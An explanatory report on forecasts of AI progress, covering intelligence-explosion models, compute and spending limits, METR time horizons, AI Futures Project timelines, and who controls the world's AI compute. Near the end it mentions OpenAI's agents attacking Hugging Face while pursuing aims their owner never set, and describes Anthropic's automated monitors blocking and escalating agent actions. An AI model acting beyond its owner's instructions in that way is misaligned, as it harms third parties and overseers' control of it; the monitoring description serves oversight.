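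Their second version counted experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs. If the price of compute halves while the largest run grows to need ten times as much compute, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. The companies kept spending a larger share of their money on compute even as such experiments became more expensive relative to workers, which suggests that they couldn't easily do without the experiments. In this version, the estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

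Better algorithms don't remove this second kind of bottleneck, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu conclude that if $\sigma$ is below 1, AI researchers could produce an explosion only if ideas got easier to find. In that case human researchers alone could produce one, and Whitfill and Wu find this scenario implausible.

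The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies almost the reverse split, though the two may define training differently. The assumption also determines how many large experiments a company could run, which the second version depends on. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

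Researchers might avoid the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a test a thousandth of the size were as informative, a company could run a thousand tests with the computing power it now uses for one. A one-time improvement like this wouldn't change the condition for an explosion, so AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Scaling laws show that some of these predictions work. But the largest past improvements in algorithms helped much more at large scale, so small tests would have understated their benefits.

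Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, but a company could use AI agents instead of human teams, or ask its managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the compute. Outsiders would learn more from almost any of these than from another analysis of the 27 observations.

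### The case that software alone is enough

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". An explosion is less certain in models of this process, because ideas keep getting harder to find even when research is fully automated.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked out the conditions for a software-driven acceleration, assuming that AI research was already fully automated. Both also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which makes a newer version of the argument. If efficiency doubles, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In the notation above, this means $u \times s$ equals 1, and the condition reduces to $r > 1$. At the baseline value of $r = 1$, progress would neither speed up nor slow down.

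Chan and colleagues use central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The ranges are wide (0.7–2.1, 0.4–2.7 and 1.1–3.2), and only the last lies entirely above 1. Averaging the underlying figures gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

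A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress 2.6-fold. That is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' point that extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Tadepalli assumes that $\lambda$ is at most 1, as do Whitfill and Wu. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $r$ stays the same, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The conclusion still holds with this lower $\lambda$, but only if $r$ stays near 1.4 throughout.

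Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day, and that one researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. The estimate also leaves no chips for the researchers' experiments.

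Chan and colleagues give several reasons why $r$ might be lower than the estimates. Compute grew quickly during the years the data cover, so some apparent progress in algorithms may have depended on that growth. The estimates also measure savings in training compute, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on savings in inference compute. On the other hand, $r$ might be higher, partly because most estimates leave out improvements after pre-training. The formula has only been checked against research effort that grew by a few per cent a year, far more slowly than it would in an explosion. Physical limits would eventually push $r$ below 1, whatever its value now.

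### More copies or better researchers

Tadepalli objects to treating more AI researchers as equivalent to better ones. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can't yet do. Greater efficiency lets a company do more of the automated tasks with the same chips, and greater capability increases the share of tasks AI can do.

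If AI can do half the tasks in research, output can rise at most about sixfold, because people still have to do the rest. If AI can do 90% of them, the maximum is about 370-fold. Both figures assume unlimited AI labour and use Tadepalli's preferred value for how easily tasks substitute for one another. But a company whose AI becomes more capable without needing less computing power to run has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

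Acceleration therefore requires both returns to be above 1. Tadepalli uses the growth of METR's time horizons to estimate the return from capability at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and estimates the return from efficiency at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. A software explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

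The 49% is best read as meaning that nobody knows whether an explosion will occur. Even so, it may be too high, because the model counts only inference compute and so leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training. The more useful result is that the growth of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. The companies could reduce that uncertainty by publishing the training compute of their recent models.

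### Loops through chips and revenue

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of chips, but AI could also help to design better chips, and companies could use the revenue from better AI to make or buy more. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought, a research organisation that Davidson works for, gives rough chances that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself once AI had automated the research. It puts them at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

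The more promising loops are also slower, because a developer can use a better algorithm almost immediately but has to wait years for a better chip or a new factory. These percentages are the judgements of people who study the subject, and there is no track record to check them against.

Feedback loops can strengthen one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8% and chip research by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Neither field could accelerate alone, but when both improve by 1%, each one's rate of progress rises by 1.1%, so together they accelerate. Burtsev applies the same reasoning to developers that learn from one another. Each company could be below the threshold by itself while the industry as a whole is above it.

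*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks like this, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

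A singularity here means that the equations reach infinity at a finite date. Nothing physical can do that, so the result is better understood as very fast growth until something outside the model stops it. The simulation also starts with software research fully automated, which leaves out the step that Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues find hardest to predict. Davidson and colleagues find that if automation advances fast enough, tasks AI can't yet do don't prevent the explosion. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

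The revenue loop could matter well before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition adds the strength of the revenue loop to that of the software loop. One part of the revenue loop's strength is the percentage by which revenue rises when training compute rises by 1%, assuming that compute purchases grow in proportion to revenue. The earlier discussion of company finances gave a rough guess of 0.6 for this percentage. Adding it to the software loop's 0.56 gives 1.16, which is above the threshold. If each point of capability is worth 3% instead of 9%, the software loop falls to 0.19 and the total to 0.79, which is below the threshold.

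Neither total deserves much confidence, but together they show that even if a software loop is too weak to accelerate on its own, it could be part of a larger loop that does. The calculation assumes that companies can spend extra revenue on more chips without the price rising, but while memory chips are scarce, much of that money would go into higher prices.

### Fast progress in some skills and slow progress in others

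Faster progress in algorithms might not speed up progress in everything people want from AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow, easily checked capabilities from the broad ones that customers pay for, and in their model only the narrow ones feed back into research. Mathematics and much of software engineering might speed up along with AI research, while messier work improves slowly.

Broad capabilities would accelerate only if the benefit from each doubling of algorithmic efficiency shrank more slowly than the time each doubling took. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the last and improves broad capabilities by 20% less, the rate of broad progress still rises by about 5% per doubling (0.80 / 0.76 ≈ 1.05). If the improvement shrinks by 30% each time, the rate falls by about 8% per doubling (0.70 / 0.76 ≈ 0.92), even though algorithms keep improving faster.

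Bottlenecks within AI research could limit the acceleration to a short spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient reduces the total compute by just under half, and improving it further hardly helps. Some processes also have a natural ceiling. If software already runs at 50% of the maximum speed possible on a chip, further improvements can at most double its speed on that chip.

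Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. An agent that only tries to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce or slow to collect. Chan and colleagues cite biology as a field where AI may have to rely on slow and expensive feedback from the real world.

The wider economy shows little sign yet of accelerating. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. This could mean that AI progress has been narrow, or that it has been broad but most firms have been slow to use it.

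## How fast capability could grow if computing power keeps growing, or stops

Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 6.5 points converts growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency into a pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

$$\text{points per year} = 6.5 \times \ln(g_T \times g_A)$$

Here $g_T$ is the factor by which training compute grows in a year, and $g_A$ is the same for algorithmic efficiency. The table is calculated from this formula and isn't a published forecast. Its last column gives the time to gain 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

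| Compute growth | Algorithmic growth | Points a year | Time to gain 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 16 | 15 months |
| 2× | 3× | 12 | 21 months |
| 1.3× | 3× | 9 | 27 months |
| None | 3× | 7 | 34 months |
| 1.3× | 1.3× | 3 | 6 years |

The first row is close to the recent pace. Compute growth would fall to roughly 1.3× if developers spent the same amount on each new training run and only the chips improved. That slowdown alone would cut the pace by almost half. If algorithms slowed down as much as compute, the pace would fall by about four fifths.

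Epoch AI has measured gains of 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, which is close to the first row. But this is a weak test of the formula, because the slope comes from the same index and probably already includes some algorithmic progress, which the formula then counts twice. A lower slope of 4.5, with algorithms improving sixfold a year, gives 14 points a year and fits the record just as well.

The two versions also give almost the same forecast if compute growth falls to 1.3×, about 9 points a year. The choice of slope therefore matters much less than whether algorithms would keep improving at their old rate once compute growth slowed.

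### Taking a larger share of existing compute

The leading developers' compute has been growing faster than the world's total, and Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 how long this could last. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's working AI compute, and their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the total triples, their share would rise by a third each year. It would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% within five.

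The room to grow runs out sooner if other developers grow as quickly. The five with the most compute are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta. Epoch AI thinks they used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 45% and grew at the same rates, they would reach 80% by the end of 2027. Reaching that share would be expensive, since other customers hold much of the remaining capacity under long contracts, and Google and Meta need a lot of their own capacity to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

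Developers can also devote more of their compute to a single training run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 forecast commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that one leading training run occupies about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it lasts. It projects that training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030, a total increase of about 1,000-fold, while installed capacity grows 2.3-fold a year.

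Training compute and the world's computing capacity can both grow at those rates for only a few years. After five years, a single training run would use about 40% of the world's capacity if training compute grew fourfold a year, and would need more than all of it at fivefold growth. If capacity instead tripled every year, as it did in 2025, the run would use 11% at fourfold growth and 32% at fivefold. The forecast can therefore hold only if chip supply keeps growing faster than the forecast estimates, or if training runs last longer, which the forecast describes as unlikely.

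### How much the economy can pay

Once this headroom runs out, capital expenditure would have to grow by a factor of about 3.1 every year to keep up fourfold growth in computing power, assuming chips do 30% more work per dollar each year (4/1.3 ≈ 3.1). Starting from Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029.

Epoch AI estimates that $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's yearly output and 3% of America's. The 2029 figure would therefore be nearly 9% of present world output, or more than a quarter of American output. After one more year of such growth, the figure would be about $29 trillion. If chips improved at the faster recent rate, which gave the earlier figure of $7 trillion for 2029, the problem would be delayed by only a few months.

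Epoch AI concludes that spending could grow like this only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. In some economic models, enormous investments are worthwhile. One model, GATE, assumes that a large enough training run could automate all work, and under its assumptions it would be best to invest $25 trillion immediately. Epoch AI calls this result dubious. Investors don't know how large a training run would have to be, or whether any run would be enough, and losing an investment that large would be ruinous. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

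Compute could still grow quickly without such sums. If capital expenditure kept rising by 70% a year from $1 trillion, it would reach about $2.9 trillion in 2029. Compute would then grow about 2.2-fold a year, and the index would rise by 12 points a year if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. If spending grew by only 20% a year, the index would rise by about 10 points a year. Economic limits could therefore slow progress noticeably well before they came close to stopping it.

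### A long slowdown after 2028

In 2025 Vladimir Nesov made a similar argument in *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, but looked at the largest training systems instead of whole companies. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Nesov calculated that a system planned for 2026, with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, would be about 160 times as fast, an increase of 3.55-fold a year. The cost of such systems was rising 2.35-fold a year.

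At that rate, a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubted anyone would pay the 2030 price unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Without further increases in spending, the speed of training systems would grow only as fast as chips improve, by about 1.4× a year. Their speed would have risen about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

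Even the 2028 step may be hard to achieve. Nesov's $140 billion system would have the speed of about 15 million H100s. That is four times the capacity Epoch AI expects at the largest known site in January 2028, so a developer would probably have to link several sites.

One reply to the post estimated future growth from chip production instead of budgets. If factories produced 30% more silicon each year, and each square millimetre did 20% more work than the year before, compute would multiply by 1.56 a year. A 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Part of the difference could come from chipmakers accepting lower profits once demand stopped surging, but Nesov calculated that even eliminating those profits would save less than three years.

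In another reply, a commenter expected a delay before anyone noticed the slowdown, because developers need time to learn how to use a much larger system and researchers can keep finding good ideas with the chips they already have. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall by half. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress might therefore not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

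Nesov also expects each increase in compute to achieve less, because text will run out. Mixture-of-experts models need less training compute to reach a given quality, but much more data per active parameter. If a model used one in 32 of its parameters at a time, the best ratio might be 240 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla rule. The largest model of 2028 would then need about 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers could repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but that probably wouldn't work very well.

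Epoch AI is more optimistic about data. Images, audio and video might increase the supply tenfold or more if training on them improves useful skills. Models can also generate more problems and solutions for reinforcement learning. When Nesov wrote, there was little public evidence that reinforcement learning gave models new abilities rather than making existing ones more reliable. The mathematical results of 2026 provide some evidence that it does give them new abilities, but they come from a field where computers can check the answers.

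### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Time horizons express the pace of progress in task length, which is more familiar than index points. METR fits a curve for each model that relates task length to the chance of success, as its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. Researchers can then read off the horizon, which is the task length at which the model has a given chance of success, such as 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that people can safely hand over every ten-hour job. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or higher.

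Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon on METR's software tasks doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a month of full-time work (about 167 hours). In its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR calculated that at that rate the horizon would reach a month 4.8 years after o1's release, in late 2029. METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to partly offset the slowdown.

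Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to calculate the size of that effect. They assume that the horizon $Y$ depends on effective compute. For algorithmic progress they use Jones's model of ideas that get harder to find, but with experimental compute $E$ in place of research labour. If $T$ is training compute, the growth rate of the horizon eventually becomes

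$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = \gamma\left(\frac{d\log T}{dt} + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\frac{d\log E}{dt}\right)$$

The exponent $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the return to research. When both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so halving one halves the other. This is because slower compute growth slows both the growth of training runs and the discovery of better algorithms.

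This link is much stronger than the one in the table of index points, where algorithms can keep improving after compute stops growing. It also rules out self-sustaining acceleration from the start, because adding researchers, human or artificial, makes no difference in the model. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that people could dispute this assumption, which they chose partly because it simplifies the calculation.

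The proportional relationship requires $\gamma$ to stay constant. To check whether it does, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so that the training methods stayed roughly the same. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizons within each group of results, and 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. The estimated $\gamma$ of 0.454 means ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. The curve flattened slightly among the largest models, and two families are too few to establish a general law.

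The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press in 2025. Under those projections, compute would grow at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. The forecast is that AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

More distant milestones are delayed longer. Suppose growth runs at its old speed until the end of 2028 and at half speed afterwards. A milestone that was then one year away at the old speed would take two years, a delay of one year, while one that was four years away would take eight, a delay of four. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has further to go to reach a given length when the slowdown begins, and its delay is longer.

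Whitfill and colleagues also tested two changes to the model. When they added human researchers, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. When they let $\gamma$ fall as compute grew, to match the slight flattening in their data, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

Adding AI researchers could matter more than either change. With the values from the version that includes labour, if compute stopped growing and total research labour, human and AI, tripled every year, horizons would grow by about 37% a year, compared with more than threefold a year on the old trend. If research labour instead grew tenfold a year, horizons would roughly double each year. That version assumes that labour can replace experimental compute moderately well, an assumption that falls between Whitfill and Wu's two incompatible estimates.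 Even then, a very large AI workforce would only partly make up for a halt in compute growth.

### Faster growth than the old trend

Recent results don't fit the proportional model very well. METR's January 2026 figures put the doubling time for horizons since 2024 at 89 days, about 2.4 times as fast as before, although a correction in March lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. Under the model, horizons could grow that fast only if compute growth rose from four- or fivefold a year to at least 28-fold, and Epoch AI's estimates don't suggest such a jump. The move to reasoning models probably explains much of the difference, because developers multiplied the compute for reinforcement learning from a small starting amount and let models work for longer on each task.

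If so, some of the extra speed may be temporary. But even a short period of fast growth could bring forward important milestones. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to a month of work takes 3.4 doublings, or about ten months at the recent speed and two years at the old one. Even at the old speed, a developer at 16 hours in late 2026 would reach a one-month horizon by about the end of 2028, before most of the compute slowdown in these forecasts.

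The answer also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and perhaps two or three times shorter on randomly chosen jobs inside AI companies. A fixed gap like this shifts a forecast by only a few doublings, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that long-range forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling time. A growing gap would be a bigger problem, because progress on easily checked tasks would no longer indicate how fast AI is improving at the rest.

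Horizon growth might also speed up for a mathematical reason. A system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, even if it wasn't arbitrarily intelligent. If some finite amount of effective compute were enough to build one, horizons would have to grow faster than any power of compute as developers approached that amount. A forecast with a constant $\gamma$ would then underestimate that growth, even if it fitted the earlier data well.

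### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The fastest well-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. These forecasts have changed a lot within a year. The group's December 2025 model forecast an automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to the Japanese technology editor 一色 (Isshiki), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026). That was about four years later than its previous model, partly because the new one accounted for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips.

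The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its founders, moved his median date for such an AI from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in an August update.

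The largest change came in November. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the new forecast. The group's forecasters all thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected the superhuman researcher in about 2030.

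Their main reason was a METR investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The two ends of that range imply very different rates of algorithmic improvement. According to the formula for index points, doubling a pace of 16 points a year would require effective compute to grow 144-fold a year instead of 12-fold. If training compute still grew fourfold a year, algorithms would have to improve 36-fold a year instead of threefold. They would have to improve only about sixfold a year at 1.3 times the old pace, which is within the range of older estimates, but more than 400-fold at 3 times. Part of any measured acceleration could also come from faster growth in compute for reinforcement learning,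 which the formula doesn't count separately.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. He also thinks forecasters should have changed their estimates months earlier, since the companies had already reported much of this acceleration. METR's findings are still valuable because outsiders produced them with unusual access to a company. But they cover one developer over a short period, and if forecasts shift by years because of a single report, later evidence could reverse them.

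### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

The fast and slow forecasts differ less about compute than their dates suggest. The AI Futures Project told a reader that growth in compute and human research labour also slows over time in its model. If AI doesn't automate research soon, much of the probability therefore moves to considerably later dates. The headroom argument concerns the years after roughly 2028, so it gives little reason to reject a forecast for 2027.

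| Forecast | Main assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| *AI in 2030* | Investors keep paying for four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute | The largest training runs grow much more slowly before 2030 |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | AI earns too little to pay for training systems costing several hundred billion dollars | Developers order such systems and spending keeps rising |
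| Whitfill and colleagues | Experimental compute limits research, whatever the supply of researchers | Compute growth halves but horizons keep growing at their old speed |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers keep speeding up progress with the chips available | The acceleration fades although developers use more AI researchers |

The first two forecasts differ mainly over money. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that AI developers' revenue was growing two- to threefold a year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. It also noted that spending plans already supported its compute forecast until 2028. Anthropic's revenue has since grown much faster than that, which makes Nesov's condition of a transformative commercial success easier to imagine. But the industry would still need several more years of rapid growth to pay for trillions of dollars of chips each year.

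Epoch AI's forecasts of capability have so far been too cautious in mathematics. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI expected AI to solve difficult mathematics benchmarks as early as 2027. It saw little sign that AI was getting better at proving a substantial new theorem without help, though it thought this could plausibly happen before 2030. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were settling open Erdős conjectures. Epoch AI had also named the automation of AI research as one of the few credible reasons progress might depart from its trend.

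OpenAI may provide a natural test of the other two forecasts. It expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its electrical capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold a year before that. Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts only a small slowdown from this, which would be hard to see in noisy results. A clearer test would need either a much sharper fall in compute growth or a company willing to hold a research team's compute fixed while adding AI researchers.

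Better measurements of algorithmic progress would help sooner. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), OpenAI published data in November 2026 on how its models' perplexity in pre-training had improved, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and lower is better. If companies also published the compute behind each result, outsiders could estimate how much the companies' pre-training methods had improved, without relying on benchmarks. Outsiders would still need separate figures for reinforcement learning, which may account for much of the recent acceleration.

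METR could also repeat its investigation at Anthropic and other developers. If AI is causing the acceleration, it should continue as models improve, even at companies whose compute is growing more slowly. If most of the acceleration came from a temporary surge in reinforcement learning, it should weaken once spending on that training becomes too large to keep multiplying. Either pattern could appear in 2027 or 2028, whereas the effects of a chip slowdown might not be obvious until the early 2030s.

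## How computing power becomes power over events, and who holds it

A model's capability is what it can do when given a task. Power is the ability to change what happens in the world, and it depends on the model's capability, how many copies are running, how fast they work and what they have permission to do. If two companies have the same model, the one that can run a million copies can do far more than the one that can run a hundred.

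That power normally belongs to whoever decides what the copies work on. If the copies pursue something their owner never asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, the system itself holds some of that power.

### Training hardware can run many copies

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, and about four of those go into working out how to adjust the parameters. Running the finished model skips that step, so it takes only about two FLOP per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. The chips that trained a model can therefore run many copies of it at once.

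Take a training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, and suppose it lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The hardware performs

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{19}$$

If the model has $10^{11}$ active parameters and writes 100 tokens a second, each copy needs $2 \times 10^{11} \times 100 = 2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per second. Dividing the total available FLOP per second by this figure gives a ceiling of about 2.9 million copies.

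The real number would be lower, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If only a tenth of the capacity were usable, the hardware could run about 290,000 copies. A model with ten times as many active parameters would reduce that to 29,000.

Each copy in this example writes about 8.6 million tokens a day. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as a researcher's daily work, so 290,000 copies would do the work of 5 million researchers, but only if the model's tokens are as useful as a researcher's.

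In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to a company figure reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* That is about a tenth of the lower estimate above, but it covers only one platform and leaves out Anthropic's customers. The comparison is also rough because Anthropic needs chips for training and experiments, and doesn't publish the size of its models.

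The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly one per agent every 80 seconds. An automated monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people. An owner with ten times as many agents would need many more reviewers or have to rely even more on automated checks.

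Owners also decide what their computing power is used for. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* in The Indian Express. For research carried out by AI, the safety share was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

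### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large American developers could use in December 2025. The last column shows each central estimate as a share of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
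| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

Together they had about 6.1 million, or 38–51% of the total, which fits Epoch AI's earlier estimate of under half. OpenAI and Anthropic had 18–24% between them, and their share has been rising.

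The ranking is uncertain. Google DeepMind may have had more computing power than OpenAI, because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic leave out chips that cloud companies use to run those developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks including these chips would add roughly 25% to each figure. The table also leaves out Chinese developers, which Epoch AI hasn't yet covered.

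Much of the remaining compute runs models from smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems that recommend posts or generate images.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents, which was three times as many as DeepMind used. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little.

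### Owning and renting

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre where SpaceXAI trained its Grok models, shows what a renter gains and what the owner keeps. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays between Colossus 1 and its other data centres. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said instead that the company rented it out because training had already moved to Colossus 2.

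Chips in a training run have to stay synchronized, so a slow group can delay the rest, but copies of a finished model can run separately. As Tom's Hardware points out, a site that was awkward for training Grok could therefore still be useful for serving Claude.

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use the whole site, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and expected access within the month. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced higher limits for paying customers at the same time. Epoch AI puts the site's capacity at 276,000 H100-equivalents, 23% of what Anthropic had five months earlier.

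Getting so much capacity within weeks was expensive. The original price for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 was $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion in total.

The owner also kept the right to take the capacity back. SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, described a deal with payments through May 2029 that either party could end on 90 days' notice. A week later Musk called the deal a 180-day lease. He promised not to leave Anthropic stranded but added that if compute became very scarce, SpaceX "might need it back at some point", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

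Musk also claimed the right to take back the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The formal announcement didn't include this condition (Fortune, 2026). If the contract does, Musk's judgement of what harms humanity could matter a great deal to Anthropic, because he had called Claude "misanthropic and evil" three months before the lease.

The two companies have since changed the terms, so neither can give notice until early 2027. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculates that this moved the earliest possible exit from November 2026 to April 2027. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic's entire compute bill averaged $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, so losing SpaceX as a supplier at short notice would seriously harm Anthropic.

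SpaceX would suffer too, because one customer brought in 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue. Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. In late November the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew a lease on about 50,000 older chips and that SpaceX had cut some rental prices by 20–35%. Neither company had confirmed this when Sen described the report in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. A week earlier, Musk had said Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts.

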